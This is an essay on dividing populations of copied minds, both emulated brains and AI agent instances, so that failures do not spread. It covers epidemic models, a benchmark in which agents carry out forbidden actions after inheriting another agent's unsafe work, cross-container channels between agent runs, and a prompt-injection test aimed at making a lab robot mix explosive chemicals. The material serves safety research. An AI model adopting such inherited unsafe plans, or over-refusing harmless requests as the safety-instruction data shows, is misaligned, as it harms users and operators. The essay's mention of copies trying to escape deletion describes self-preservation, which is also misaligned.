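# Dividing populations of copied minds so that failures do not spread

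## Copied minds, clans and the two ways many copies fail together

A copied mind is a mind that runs in many instances at the same time. It can be a brain emulation, or "em", which is a computer model of one particular person's brain, detailed enough to respond as that brain would. Nobody has made an em. A copied mind can also be an AI model, and companies already routinely train a model once and then run it in thousands of separate sessions, each with its own task. Each running instance is a copy, and all copies descended from one original mind or trained model form a clan.

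Large clans carry an unusual risk because ten thousand copies of one person have the same blind spots, whereas most people in a human workforce of that size would not make the particular mistake that one of their colleagues makes. The copies probably also talk to one another a good deal. One remedy is to divide the clan into groups with limited contact, though how much that helps depends on how the copies come to fail.

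### How copies begin alike and drift apart

Two copies are identical only at the moment of copying. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson tries to work out in detail what a society of copied minds would look like. He describes a new em, or emulated mind, as having exactly the memories and mental habits of its source, though its experiences diverge from then on. The word "clan" is his, but he uses it only for ems. Computational Complexity's *Robin Hanson's Ems* (2016) notes that an owner could also tweak an em slightly, which can add to the differences between copies.

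AI copies drift differently from ems. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, describe sessions of a language model whose behaviour changes as their context changes, while the weights, the learned numbers that define the model, stay fixed. The context is everything the session has read and written so far, including its instructions, tool results, messages from other agents and its own earlier steps. Replacing the session with a new one removes the drift, unless the new session reads notes left by the old one. An em's experiences alter the mind itself. The nearest thing to a fresh session is an archived copy, which Hanson thinks ems could afford to save at least every five subjective minutes, but going back to one loses whatever the em has learned since it was saved.

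A clan therefore has a family tree. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* gives the example of copies of Elon Musk who remember different lives, some from a branch made in 2105 and others with a common ancestor in 2120. All of them would have any bad habit from the original human's youth, but one that an ancestor picked up in 2115 would be limited to that ancestor's descendants, at least until somebody passed it on.

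### Why employers would copy a few minds very many times

Hanson argues that an employer who trains one em and then copies it pays for the training only once. In the Slate Star Codex review's example, a firm with a thousand openings for programmers finds one very able and hard-working person and copies her a thousand times. Talking to Gizmodo, Hanson imagined a billion copies of a single good lawyer. Since every em needs roughly the same hardware, an employer has little reason to run the second-best candidate, and competition drives most wages to the most productive clans, which Hanson estimates would number a thousand. In a population of trillions, a typical leading clan would then have billions of copies.

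Hanson expects the top few clans to slowly take a larger share of jobs and capital. His chapter *Variations* gives several reasons, including random drift in how much capital each clan holds and better knowledge of which clans suit which work. He also thinks employers would want trainees who vary a lot, so that they can find an outstanding one, but workers who vary very little. Workers who are so similar will also tend to make the same mistakes.

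Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* describes employers duplicating whole successful teams as well as individuals, and short-lived copies, or "spurs", that do one task and then end. Hanson expects spurs to do most of the work. A spur that picks up a wrong idea has little time to pass it on before it ends, but if a team had the wrong idea before it was duplicated, every duplicate starts with it.

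Hanson acknowledges that all of this is conditional. According to the Slate Star Codex review, he expects his analysis to usefully inform at least 30 percent of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10 percent when he allows for the chance that they do not. One assumption already looks doubtful. He thought ems would arrive while other kinds of AI were less than halfway to human ability, but so far AI models have been copied on a mass scale and there are no ems. In a page-by-page reply at Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan argues that ems would be docile property, so they would belong to their owners' teams and have no reason to form clans. This is a serious objection to Hanson's account of em loyalty and politics, but it weakens the point about failure much less. A thousand docile copies of one programmer would still have that programmer's blind spots, and Caplan himself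 agrees that firms would copy productive teams whole.

### What a clan shares, and what Hanson says about its risks

In Hanson's account, clan members share a mental style and memories of early life. They also trust one another more than families or identical twins do today, so the clan becomes a unit for finance, legal liability and politics. An em could ask for help at any time from what Hanson calls "super-twins", and could hear life-coaching based on statistics about similar copies as a voice in its head. Each of these arrangements lets one copy's experience influence the others.

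Some of the customs Hanson predicts would reduce this contact. He thinks ems would want only one member of each clan in any social setting, and that clans would bond better if members avoided meeting directly. His reasons are social, and his chapter summaries don't connect these customs with stopping errors. He also predicts that clans would discourage open disagreement among their members for the sake of unity. This would probably make errors harder to stop, because a copy that noticed a mistake common to the clan would have a reason to keep quiet.

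Hanson's main security worry is mind-theft, in which someone steals a copy and runs it. He says this could lead to torture, slavery, exposed secrets and lost investments, and that many strategies exist to prevent it. A thief could also use the stolen copy to prepare attacks on the others, trying tricks on it in private until one worked. *What If Everyone Was A Clone?* imagines a world of biological clones where medical researchers have a similar advantage, because a finding about a few members of a clan holds for the rest.

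Disease gets less attention. Hanson writes that well-designed computers can be secure from "theft, assault, and disease", and Caplan asks why computer viruses would not plague ems as germs plague people. Caplan's expectation is the better default, though Hanson does list harder computer security among the variations on his main scenario. Hanson also thinks nepotism within clans could make professional experts less reliable, which is fairly close to a fault shared by a whole clan. But his chapter summaries do not discuss a single flaw that makes every member fail at once, or whether a clan should keep its members apart for safety.

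### Partitions, channels, cross-links and firebreaks

Suppose a firm runs a hundred copies of one accountant. A channel is anything through which the state of one copy can affect another, such as messages, a shared file, a shared tool or a shared round of training. A partition is a group of copies that communicate freely with each other but only in restricted ways with copies outside the group. The firm might set up ten offices of ten accountants, each with its own notes and chat.

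A cross-link is a channel that joins copies in different partitions, such as a monthly memo from one office to another. A firebreak is a restriction on cross-links meant to stop a failure from crossing. For example, the firm could abolish the memo, allow only figures in it, or have a person check it before it goes out.

The definition of a channel must be this broad because copies can influence one another by more than technical means. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary monograph by two Federal Reserve economists, models persuasion between AI agents as a second route beside their technical connections. In this model, cutting the technical network into segments no longer caps the damage once persuasion can sustain an outbreak on its own.

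### One wrong rule and one new form

Suppose one of the hundred accountants misremembers a tax rule and writes in the shared notes that clients may deduct the whole cost of a car in the first year. A second copy reads the note, believes it because it is the kind of thing she would have concluded herself, and repeats it to a third. This is contagion, a failure that passes from one copy to another through a channel. If all hundred share the same notes, they may all file bad returns, but if the offices are separate and the firebreaks hold, the mistake affects no more than ten copies.

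In the other story, nobody passes anything on. The tax office issues a new form on which a familiar phrase has a new meaning. Each accountant opens the form alone, reads the phrase in its old sense and enters the wrong figure. This is common-cause failure, in which many copies fail because they share a flaw and meet the same trigger, even with no channel between them. *Book review and policy discussion*, a review of the book *Diversity and Complexity*, gives the example of a hive of genetically identical bees, which would all feel too hot at the same temperature and all respond at once. Dividing the accountants into ten offices does not prevent the error, and neither would a hundred offices with one accountant in each. The firebreaks may even do some harm, because if one copy spots the new meaning, her warning will take longer to reach the others.

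Some invented figures show how much the two cases differ. Suppose each copy has a one percent chance per year of inventing a wrong rule, which always spreads through its whole partition and never beyond it. With all hundred copies in one partition, the chance that the entire clan applies a wrong rule at some point in the year is about 63 percent. With ten partitions of ten, each partition has a chance of just under 10 percent, and the chance that all ten go wrong in the same year is below one in ten billion. Now suppose there is also a one percent chance per year that a form arrives which this accountant, and therefore every copy, misreads. Dividing the firm doesn't change that chance, so it makes up almost all of the divided firm's remaining risk that every copy fails.

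Nagaraj and Lee reach the same distinction with much heavier mathematics. They model a fleet of agents built on one foundation model (a large general-purpose model that many applications share). The shared model sets a minimum for the average loss in the worst cases, and adding more agents doesn't lower it. Segmenting the fleet changes how far contagion can travel, but the minimum falls only if someone prevents the harmful action or ends the common dependence on one model. Nagaraj and Lee say that their numbers are illustrative and that their mathematical model has not been fitted to real data, so the monograph supports the structure of the argument but gives no estimate of the size of either risk.

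### Telling the two apart

A useful test is whether a copy would still have failed if the other copies had never run. The accountant who misread the form would have misread it anyway, but the one who picked up the car rule from a colleague's note would probably have avoided the mistake. The test also helps classify failures from shared documents, which can otherwise look like either case. If an outside publisher printed an error in the firm's tax manual, the failure is common-cause, because switching off any one copy would change nothing. If a copy wrote the manual, the failure is contagion through a channel that reaches every copy.

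Shared training can turn one kind of failure into the other. Suppose the accountants are instances of an AI model, and their employer trains the next version on their finished returns. One copy's wrong rule may then enter the weights, and every later copy would start with it.

In practice the test is hard to apply, because an observer usually sees only that many copies did the same thing. Wu and colleagues face this difficulty with reports from 2026 that AI agents on separate tasks converged on one message board. A hidden channel between the sessions would explain the convergence, but so would common instructions, independent discovery or information already on the public web. They distinguish between inventing an unsafe strategy and adopting one that another agent supplies. An agent that almost never invents a forbidden shortcut may still follow one that looks like established work. An operator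 who measures only how often single copies go wrong by themselves would miss this risk.

The same flaw can contribute to both kinds of failure. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that agents on one model can fail together on the same input, and that their agreement then looks like reliability. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that agents with a common model are less able to correct an error they receive from one another, because they share the blind spot that let it through. Errors therefore probably spread more easily in a clan than in a mixed group of the same size with the same channels. This is a reason to use firebreaks inside a clan, even though they don't remove the shared flaw.

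### The design problem

Whoever runs a large clan has to choose how many copies to put in each partition and what to allow through the channels between them. In one big partition, every copy can learn from every other, but a single wrong rule can reach them all. Giving each copy its own partition stops contagion completely, provided the firebreaks hold, but gives up shared learning and the close coordination that the researcher Carl Shulman had in mind when he wrote of emulations as "superorganisms". A sensible choice lies somewhere in between and depends on how readily failures pass between copies, how much the copies gain from contact, and how often a firebreak leaks.

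Two searches of the preprint literature found no work devoted to this choice as a whole. That is weak evidence that none exists, and Nagaraj and Lee come close in their treatment of segmentation. The rest of the answer has to come from fields that have faced parts of the problem. Percolation theory, which studies when scattered connections join into one large network, and epidemic theory both deal with how far a failure spreads. Naval architects have long divided hulls so that one hole does not sink the ship. Intelligence services and clandestine groups know the drawbacks of keeping colleagues ignorant of one another. Foresters who plant clones have had to decide how many identical trees to risk in one place, which is the closest existing match to a clan with a shared flaw. The events of 2026 have added some early evidence from large numbers of AI agents running on the same model.

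## How a failure spreads from copy to copy

In the example of the hundred accountants, a wrong rule always reached everybody in its partition. Real mistakes don't always spread that far, because a colleague may never open the note, or may look up the rule and find that it is wrong. Epidemiologists have a simple method for working out whether an infection will die out after a few cases or spread through a population, and most of it also applies to copied minds.

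### The reproduction number

Suppose the firm now runs 10,000 copies of the accountant, and each copy swaps notes with about 20 others from anywhere in the firm. A copy who has picked up the wrong rule about cars passes it to each contact with probability q. With c contacts, she passes it to b = cq others on average, and b is the reproduction number. If c = 20 and q = 10 percent, b is 2, so one failed copy leads to two more, then four, then eight.

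If q is only 2.5 percent, b is 0.5 and each round of failures is on average half the size of the last. The whole outbreak, including the starting failure, then averages 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or 2 copies. For any b below 1, the average is 1/(1 − b), which gives 10 copies at b = 0.9 and 100 at b = 0.99. A larger clan doesn't make these outbreaks larger. When b is above 1, the formula no longer applies, because each round tends to be bigger than the last and the outbreak can grow until it runs short of copies that have not yet failed. Small changes in q therefore matter most near the threshold at b = 1.

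How quickly the firm corrects a failed copy also affects q. *The spread of epidemic disease on networks* (Newman, 2002) gives the formula q = 1 − exp(−rτ), where r is the rate at which a failed copy has dangerous contact with a given colleague and τ is how long she stays failed. If r is 0.1 per day and the firm takes a week to correct her, q is about 50 percent and b is about 10. If the firm takes a day, b falls to 1.9. To get b below 1, the firm would have to correct her within about twelve hours.

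### How large an outbreak becomes

Newman calculates how far an outbreak above the threshold will reach without tracking the order of events. For each pair of copies in contact, a weighted coin toss decides in advance whether the failure would cross between them. Newman then removes the links it would not cross. The outbreak consists of every copy still connected to the starting failure, directly or through other copies.

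This turns the epidemic into a problem in percolation theory. If copies have fewer than one kept link each on average, the links form only small clusters. Once the average passes one, a single giant cluster appears, containing a roughly fixed share of the clan regardless of the clan's size. The average number of kept links is cq, so the percolation threshold is the same as the epidemic threshold, b = 1.

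Let S be the share of the clan in the giant cluster. A copy escapes only if none of her kept links leads into it. On average bS of them do, and when links fall at random, the chance that none does is exp(−bS). That chance must equal the share of copies that escape, which is 1 − S. The result is the final-size equation:

S = 1 − exp(−bS)

The numerical solution for S is about 31 percent at b = 1.2, 58 percent at b = 1.5, 80 percent at b = 2 and 94 percent at b = 3.

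A failure causes a large outbreak only if it starts in the giant cluster, which happens with probability S. At b = 2, about one wrong rule in five dies out after reaching a handful of copies, and the rest each reach about 8,000 accountants. At b = 1.2, more than two in three die out. A firm could therefore see several mistakes die out and wrongly conclude that it was below the threshold. *Second look at the spread of epidemics on networks*, a later check of Newman's method, confirms the threshold and the final size, though the chance of a large outbreak can be lower than S if some copies stay failed much longer than others.

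All this assumes that copies have roughly similar numbers of contacts. In one of Newman's examples, most members of the network have few contacts and a small number have many, and large outbreaks become possible once q passes 0.329. A standard model that ignores this inequality puts the threshold at 0.558. The gap is much wider if 100 of the 10,000 accountants are coordinators with 500 contacts each and the rest have 10. The average is then about 15 contacts, which would suggest a threshold at q = 6.7 percent, but Newman's formula puts it at about 0.6 percent. Coordinators are more likely to catch the wrong rule and can pass it to far more colleagues. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), a review of the field, describes networks so unequal that the threshold vanishes. A notes file that everybody reads and writes probably has much the same effect as a coordinator with 10,000 contacts.

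### What sealed partitions change

Nagaraj and Lee apply the same equation to a fleet of AI agents and then cut the fleet into m equal partitions with no cross-links. A single starting failure cannot leave its own partition. Inside it, the outbreak reaches the same share S of the copies that it would have reached in the undivided fleet, so the damage to the whole fleet is at most S/m. In their worked case b is 2. Applied to the accountants, it gives these approximate figures:

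| Partitions | Copies in each | Copies that fail in a large outbreak | Share of the struck partition | Share of the clan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 8,000 | 80% | 80% |
| 4 | 2,500 | 2,000 | 80% | 20% |
| 16 | 625 | 500 | 80% | 5% |

The fourth column doesn't change. An office of 625 that picks up the wrong rule still loses about 500 of its copies when it is sealed off from the others. Sealing doesn't make starting failures rarer either. It does let the other fifteen offices carry on as before, provided that the partitions don't leak, persuasion can't get around the barriers, and no other office has a starting failure at the same time.

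Nagaraj and Lee simulated 4,000 agents and found that the outbreaks matched S/m to within a fraction of a percent. But the theorem describes the limit of a very large population, and they present it as a design heuristic for real fleets. It is a poor guide to very small partitions, where being just below the threshold is not very reassuring. An outbreak of ten copies is hardly noticeable in a clan of a million, but it would affect everyone in an office of ten. Like the other numbers in this preliminary monograph, b = 2 is only illustrative, and nobody has measured b for a real clan.

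The theorem also assumes that b stays the same inside each partition, which means that copies who lose contacts in other offices replace them with new ones in their own. If they don't, four partitions leave each accountant with about 5 contacts instead of 20, and b falls from 2 to 0.5. The average outbreak is then 2 copies, where the theorem would allow 2,000. In a later chapter, Nagaraj and Lee treat segmentation as dividing the reproduction number. Accountants who need twenty colleagues to check their figures will probably find twenty in their own office, so the theorem is the safer guide for them. If most of the old contacts were idle chat, dividing the firm could keep outbreaks far smaller than S/m. An operator could find out which case applies by counting contacts before and after the division.

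### Exposure and adoption

A failure crosses a link only if the receiving copy encounters it and then acts on it. The probability q is therefore the chance of exposure multiplied by the chance of adoption after exposure. If an accountant reads half of her colleagues' notes and trusts a fifth of what she reads, q is 10 percent. Halving either figure would lower b from 2 to 1.

Wu and colleagues at Tencent's Zhuque Lab studied the two factors separately in AI agents. For exposure, they examined 14 cases of agents deployed for testing, taken from 15 public code repositories. The agents in these tests work on separate tasks and are not meant to communicate. Wu and colleagues traced the default settings and ran five small experiments to see whether information could cross between runs anyway.

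In some systems, data could pass from one run to another. mini-SWE-agent, a widely available coding agent, starts each run in its own container, a walled-off software environment, but its default settings put the containers on a common network. In a test, three newly created markers placed in one container could all be read from another, and switching off the second container's network blocked the transfer. In the scoring software for SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, one attempt could overwrite files from another because both used the same workspace. Other systems were better separated. Harbor gives every project its own network, and the same kind of transfer failed there.

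The audit shows that unintended channels exist, but not how common they are, because Wu and colleagues picked the cases deliberately. The researchers supplied the address of the other container and used no language model in these experiments, so no AI agent found a channel by itself. An operator who counts only the intended contacts within a clan may still underestimate c.

To measure adoption, Wu and colleagues built a benchmark of 20 simulated office and technical tasks, such as customer refunds, software releases and the handling of medical data. Each task offered the agent a harmful way to finish and a safe one. The agent met each task in three forms. It received an ordinary request, or a direct request to do the harmful thing, or another agent's half-finished unsafe work with an instruction to continue. A modified model with weakened safety training had produced the unsafe work in advance.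 A protected log recorded harm only if the receiving agent itself carried out the forbidden action. The main results come from four "routes", meaning models as a particular provider serves them:

| Route | Harm on normal tasks | Harm after a direct request | Harm after exposure to unsafe work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| deepseek-v4-flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| glm-5.3-flash-ioa | 0% | 10% | 40% |
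| glm-5.3-ioa | 0% | 20% | 55% |

A model can thus be much more likely to adopt an unsafe plan than to invent one. Three of the routes also caused harm much more often when they inherited work than when they were bluntly asked for the same harm. For deepseek-v4-flash, nine scenarios changed from harmless to harmful with inherited work, and none changed the other way. The count was seven to none for glm-5.3-ioa and seven to one for glm-5.3-flash-ioa. The Qwen result is weaker evidence on this point, because that model did nearly everything it was asked in either form. Wu and colleagues report two further routes separately because these could accept the inherited work only in a different format. The rate of harm rose on both, from 60 to 100 percent on one and from about 21 to 53 percent on the other.

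The agents were less likely to follow the unsafe work when Wu and colleagues cut it short. The glm-5.3-flash-ioa model caused harm in 6 of 60 trials, and in all six the fragment still contained a complete proposed action. The deepseek model caused no harm in 60 trials, but it also fixed nothing, and it ran out of time or left the task unresolved in every trial.

Each route attempted each normal task once in each form, and Wu and colleagues calculate that a clean record over 20 tasks is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14 percent. Even a tiny rate would matter in a large clan. If 10,000 copies each make 100 decisions a day and one decision in 100,000 goes wrong spontaneously, the firm should expect ten starting failures a day. Better training might cut this to one every ten days, but it would leave b unchanged unless it also made copies more resistant to one another's mistakes.

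Wu and colleagues found fairly good evidence that adoption can be high once exposure happens, but they rightly warn against reading a reproduction number off their results. If the adoption rates could go straight into the model, a failed copy would have to expose more than 2.5 others for b to pass 1 at 40 percent adoption, and just over one at 95 percent. Their test covers a single handover, though, with the exposure supplied by the researchers, and an agent that carries out a harmful action doesn't necessarily pass it on. They did not observe a self-sustaining outbreak, or even one complete chain in which an agent went wrong by itself, reached another through an unintended channel and led it astray.

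### Why copies may be worse placed than people

People differ in how easily they fall for a given mistake, and this limits how far it spreads. *From Individual-Based Stochastic Epidemics to Heterogeneous SIR Equations* (Izyumtseva, KhudaBukhsh and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a given average susceptibility, the largest outbreak occurs when everybody is equally susceptible. In a varied population, the most susceptible members tend to fail early, so those who remain are less susceptible and the spread slows.

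Differences in susceptibility can make an outbreak much smaller. Suppose half the people in a workforce would never believe the car rule, the other half are twice as gullible as the average, and b again starts at 2. The outbreak stops at about 40 percent of the workforce, compared with 80 percent for a clan of identical copies. Both groups have the same threshold, because early growth depends only on average susceptibility. *Power-Law Population Heterogeneity Governs Epidemic Waves* (2020) finds that in strongly varied populations an epidemic reaches only a small fraction of members.

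However, the comparison holds the average fixed, while an employer can choose to copy someone who differs from it. If she picks an unusually sceptical accountant, b may be below 1 for the whole clan, whereas it could be above 1 for a mixed workforce with more gullible members. Uniformity therefore doesn't always make contagion worse, but it makes the outcome depend heavily on one mind's weaknesses. Real clans would also not be perfectly uniform, because copies differ somewhat in what they have recently read and done.

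This also makes average adoption rates harder to interpret. Suppose a benchmark finds 40 percent adoption. This could mean that each copy has a 40 percent chance of following any unsafe plan, or that all copies follow the same 40 percent of plans and reject the rest. If a failed copy exposes two others, the average gives b = 0.8, which looks safe. But in the second case, b is 2 for 40 percent of plans, and any of those plans could spread to most of the clan. The Tencent results cannot distinguish these cases because each task was run only once. Repeating each task many times on the same model would distinguish them, and is probably more useful for a clan than adding new tasks.

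Copies may also be harder to cure. Newman assumes in his equations that anyone who recovers is immune, as people usually are for a while after influenza. Wu and colleagues don't assume this of AI agents, because a reset session is as susceptible as it was at the start. In a simple model where corrected copies can fail again immediately, b = 2 leaves about half the clan in error at any given time until somebody intervenes. The threshold is still b = 1, but the final-size equation no longer describes the damage, since the same copies can fail repeatedly. *Herd immunity under individual variation and reinfection* (2020) finds that when immunity is too weak, a disease persists however much individuals vary.

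Ems would probably do better here than current AI models. An em accountant who has been embarrassed by the car rule will remember it, as a person would, but a new AI session starts with no memory of the mistake or the correction. The operator can make up for this by adding the correction to every copy's standing instructions. This is quicker than teaching 10,000 people, but it requires a channel that reaches every partition.

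## What copies lose when they cannot share learning or coordinate

The channels that carry a wrong rule through a clan also carry useful discoveries. When one accountant finds a quicker way to fill in a form, the other 9,999 can learn it by reading her note. Firebreaks slow or stop this exchange and make it harder for copies to divide up their work.

### What a shared lesson is worth

A message helps only the copies that read it, while a note in a shared file can also help later ones. Training AI models on the work of many sessions can pass a discovery to every later copy. Ems have no equally convenient method, because a firm that replaced all its em accountants with new copies of the one who made the discovery would lose what the others had learned.

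Suppose the firm has ten offices of 1,000 accountants each, and working out how to handle a new kind of return takes 2,000 hours of research. If the offices share their results, the research is done once. If they are sealed off from each other, each office has to do it, which takes an extra 18,000 hours. That is very little compared with the roughly 20 million hours the accountants work each year. But if the undivided firm spent 5 percent of its time on research like this, ten sealed offices would need to spend 50 percent to learn the same things. If the same accountants were split into twenty sealed offices, they would have no time left for clients.

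Offices that cannot share what they learn would probably give up some research. Suppose a firm has 10,000 copies working as accountants, with 1,000 in each office, and 2,000 hours of research would produce a method that saves each accountant one hour. The whole firm would save 10,000 hours, for a net gain of 8,000. A single office would save only 1,000 hours, less than the research takes, so no office has a reason to do it and the firm misses out on the net gain.

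Other discoveries depend on luck and can't be scheduled. If the whole firm would find a shortcut after a month on average, each of its ten sealed offices would take ten months on average, and the last would take about 29. If a person spent a month checking each discovery before sending it to the other offices, every office would have the shortcut after about two months on average. A slow cross-link can therefore keep most of the value of sharing, but it is too slow for warnings that copies need within the hour.

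Large clans can also learn by experiment. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) imagines trying different teaching methods on thousands or millions of copies of an em and using the most productive copy as the template for the next generation. Partitions that cannot compare results have to run smaller trials. If the results follow a bell curve, the best of 1,000 copies will be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 100 about 2.5. Dividing a trial of 1,000 copies into ten separate trials would therefore reduce the gain in each generation by a little over a fifth.

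### Experiments on groups that communicate less

These calculations all assume that copies search equally well with or without contact. Several experiments suggest that groups can search better with less contact, because people who constantly see one another's work may settle on the same idea too early.

In *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007), Lazer and Friedman simulated agents that each have a plan made up of yes-or-no decisions. The value of one decision depends on some of the others. An agent can change one decision at random or copy a neighbour's plan, and does so if the new plan is better. According to *Problem Complexity in Parallel Problem Solving* (Herrmann, Grahl and Rothlauf, 2014), networks that spread information quickly did better at first, but slower networks did better in the long run. In a fast network, everyone soon copies the best plan found so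 far, and they can get stuck there if no single change improves it, even when a very different plan would be better. In 2010, Fang, Lee and Schilling simulated an organisation of semi-isolated subgroups and found that it learned most with a moderate number of links between the groups.

Mason and Watts found the opposite in people. Their *Collaborative learning in networks* (2012) reports 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 players chose places on a map to drill for oil over 15 rounds. Each player could see the choices and earnings of three neighbours. All the networks had the same number of links, but groups earned more in the networks where information needed fewer steps to get from one player to another.

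The evidence from this experiment is weaker than it first appears. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) reanalysed 232 of the human games. The probability of a relationship this strong arising by chance was about 1 percent when each game was counted separately, but about 8 percent when only the averages of the eight networks were compared. Herrmann and colleagues also point out that Mason and Watts found no significant difference in how often groups found the best place to drill. Quick communication seems to have raised players' earnings during the game, but it is less clear that it helped them discover anything.

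In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) asked 144 students, in groups of six, to find a cure for an imaginary virus. The most effective treatments required two intermediate discoveries, as Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?* explains. In some groups all six members could see each other's solutions. Others worked as three pairs and, according to the review *Collective minds*, exchanged members twice. For the most complex remedies, ASU News' *The pitfalls of knowing more* (2016) reports success rates of 58 percent with partial contact and zero with full contact. However, the task suited separated groups, because different pairs could make different discoveries, which they then needed the exchanges to combine. In a later model, described in *Divide and conquer*, Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018) found that knowledge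 accumulated fastest when the population was neither fully connected nor too fragmented.

Contact can also be intermittent. Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018), in *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, asked groups of three people to find the shortest route through a set of cities. Some saw their partners' solutions in every round, some only in certain rounds, and some never. People with occasional contact found the best route about as often as those who worked alone, and their average solution was about as good as that of people in constant contact. Bernstein and colleagues also let people save and reload their own best solutions. This raised the average but reduced exploration, much as constant contact did. A copy that always starts from old notes may therefore explore less, even if it is isolated from other copies.

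*Impact of network structure on collective learning* (Brackbill and Centola, 2020) provides the best evidence from skilled work. In 16 data science competitions, groups whose networks spread information less efficiently consistently found better solutions. Participants adopted another person's solution only if it was better than their own, as in the Lazer and Friedman simulation.

How people learn from one another may explain much of the disagreement. *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* reproduces both results in a simulation. Slow networks do better when everyone copies the best solution they can see, and fast networks do better when everyone copies the most common one. The problem's difficulty also matters. Herrmann and colleagues compared 100 simulated agents arranged in a line with 100 who could all see each other. The agents in the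 line found the best plan more often on problems of medium difficulty, but the difference shrank on very easy and very hard ones.

For a clan, these studies support restricted contact much more than complete isolation, because the groups that benefited from separation could still pass on what they found. The firm's accountants might benefit from working on a hard problem in separate offices for a while and then comparing answers, but separation would not help them look up a known rule.

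### When every group starts with the same idea

Separation helps a search only if the groups look in different places. People do this partly because they differ from one another, but copies may all start in the same place. If the accountant picks the obvious approach 95 percent of the time, all ten offices will pick it about 60 percent of the time. When they do, the firm pays for ten searches and learns little more than it would from one.

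He and colleagues found an extreme case of this with AI agents. They had 16 copies of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with publicly available weights, play the Mason and Watts game on new maps with the same eight networks. Over 480 games, 7,677 of the copies' 7,680 first choices were the exact centre of the map. So the 16 players usually learned no more from the first round than one player would have.

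In a second set of 480 games, He and colleagues added one sentence telling each copy to make its first choice at random. The average payoff rose by 9.4 points on a scale of 0 to 100, while the choice among the eight networks made a difference of less than 3 points. The groups also came much closer to finding the best spot:

| Players | Games in which the group found a payoff of at least 99 |
|---|---|
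| AI copies with the ordinary instructions | 25–54%, depending on the difficulty of the map |
| AI copies told to start at random | 62–76% |
| Conventional statistical search programs | 91–99% |

People had earned more in networks that spread information quickly, but the AI copies clearly did so only with the random start. He and colleagues found no sign that slower networks did better on harder maps. But all their networks were connected, so the experiment provides little evidence about sealed partitions. It also used one model, one form of instructions and a simple game.

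The random start did not keep the copies apart for long. By the last round they were 2 to 3 squares from each other on average, compared with 10 for people. Copies with the random start chose a spot close to a neighbour's last choice 86 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for copies without it and 54 percent for people. The correlation between how often a player copied and how much it earned was 0.69 for people, 0.42 for copies with the random start and 0.25 for those without it. If AI copies behave this way in other work, they could lose the variety that makes separate groups useful and easily pick up one another's mistakes.

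An operator can restore some variety by assigning different approaches to different partitions. If the ten accounting offices drew lots between the obvious approach and one alternative, the chance that all ten would use the obvious one would fall from 60 percent to about one in a thousand. The ems would also become more varied as their offices gained experience with different clients. But drawing lots cannot introduce an approach that the accountant never thinks of.

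The similarity of copies also weakens some of the case for close teamwork. *Copy or collaborate?* (2025) distinguishes copying a finished solution from collaborating on a new one, where people combine different perspectives. In its model, highly connected groups do best when they mainly collaborate, and especially when they collaborate first and copy later. A thousand copies of one accountant have far fewer perspectives to combine than a thousand different people. They can still pool facts from their different clients, but they will tend to interpret those facts the same way.

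### Safety that makes copies less helpful

An operator can make copies more suspicious of the messages they receive instead of cutting the channels between them. In the epidemic model, this lowers the chance of adoption but does not change exposure. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) measured what copies lose as a result. They simulated a chemistry laboratory in which seven agents, all using the same language model, had different jobs. After the agents had begun to work together, the experimenters sent one of them a malicious message meant to get the laboratory robot to mix chemicals that would explode. The agents could spread the message by passing on their own versions.

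Peigné and colleagues tested two kinds of defence. The first was a general safety instruction. The second was a "vaccine", a false memory of having dealt safely with an unrelated malicious request. Each had a passive form, which encouraged the agent to refuse or be wary, and an active form, which also encouraged it to stop the spread. In a separate test, the researchers sent agents odd but harmless requests to see whether they would still cooperate. These are the averages over five OpenAI models:

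| Defence | Simulations without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instruction | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instruction | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The instructions made agents reject harmless requests along with harmful ones. One version of GPT-4o accepted 92 percent of harmless requests without a defence and only 17 percent with the active instruction. On average, the vaccines caused almost no drop in acceptance of harmless requests. The active vaccine also gave the best protection, though the passive one did nothing to protect the weakest model. An operator therefore doesn't always have to give up cooperation for safety. For ems, a realistic drill might serve the same purpose as a vaccine without anyone planting a false memory.

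These numbers deserve only limited weight. Willingness to follow an odd request is only a rough measure of teamwork, and Peigné and colleagues did not check whether the laboratory got less work done. They used models from 2024 and only 12 malicious prompts. The experiment also left every channel open, so it cannot show what the agents would lose if a firebreak closed some of them. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) uses "multi-agent security tax" for this trade-off in general and still lists efficient collaboration under security controls as an open problem.

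### Superorganisms and the people outside them

Coordination could matter even more than shared learning. Shulman defines a superorganism as a group of related ems, each willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Such a group could save a copy of an accountant when she is most alert, run a fresh copy for each short task and delete it afterwards. He thinks this might multiply productivity several times for tasks that take less than an hour. A member of a superorganism would accept deletion because other copies would carry on, whereas an em who cared mainly about her own survival would try to escape.

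Shulman thinks frequent replacement would also keep the group's values stable. The group could examine one saved copy thoroughly, then use it to replace each working copy before her experiences changed her loyalties. Copies who trusted each other this much could protect trade secrets and keep agreements without courts. In a competitive market where wages barely cover the cost of running an em, even a modest advantage could let superorganisms outbid everyone else for hardware.

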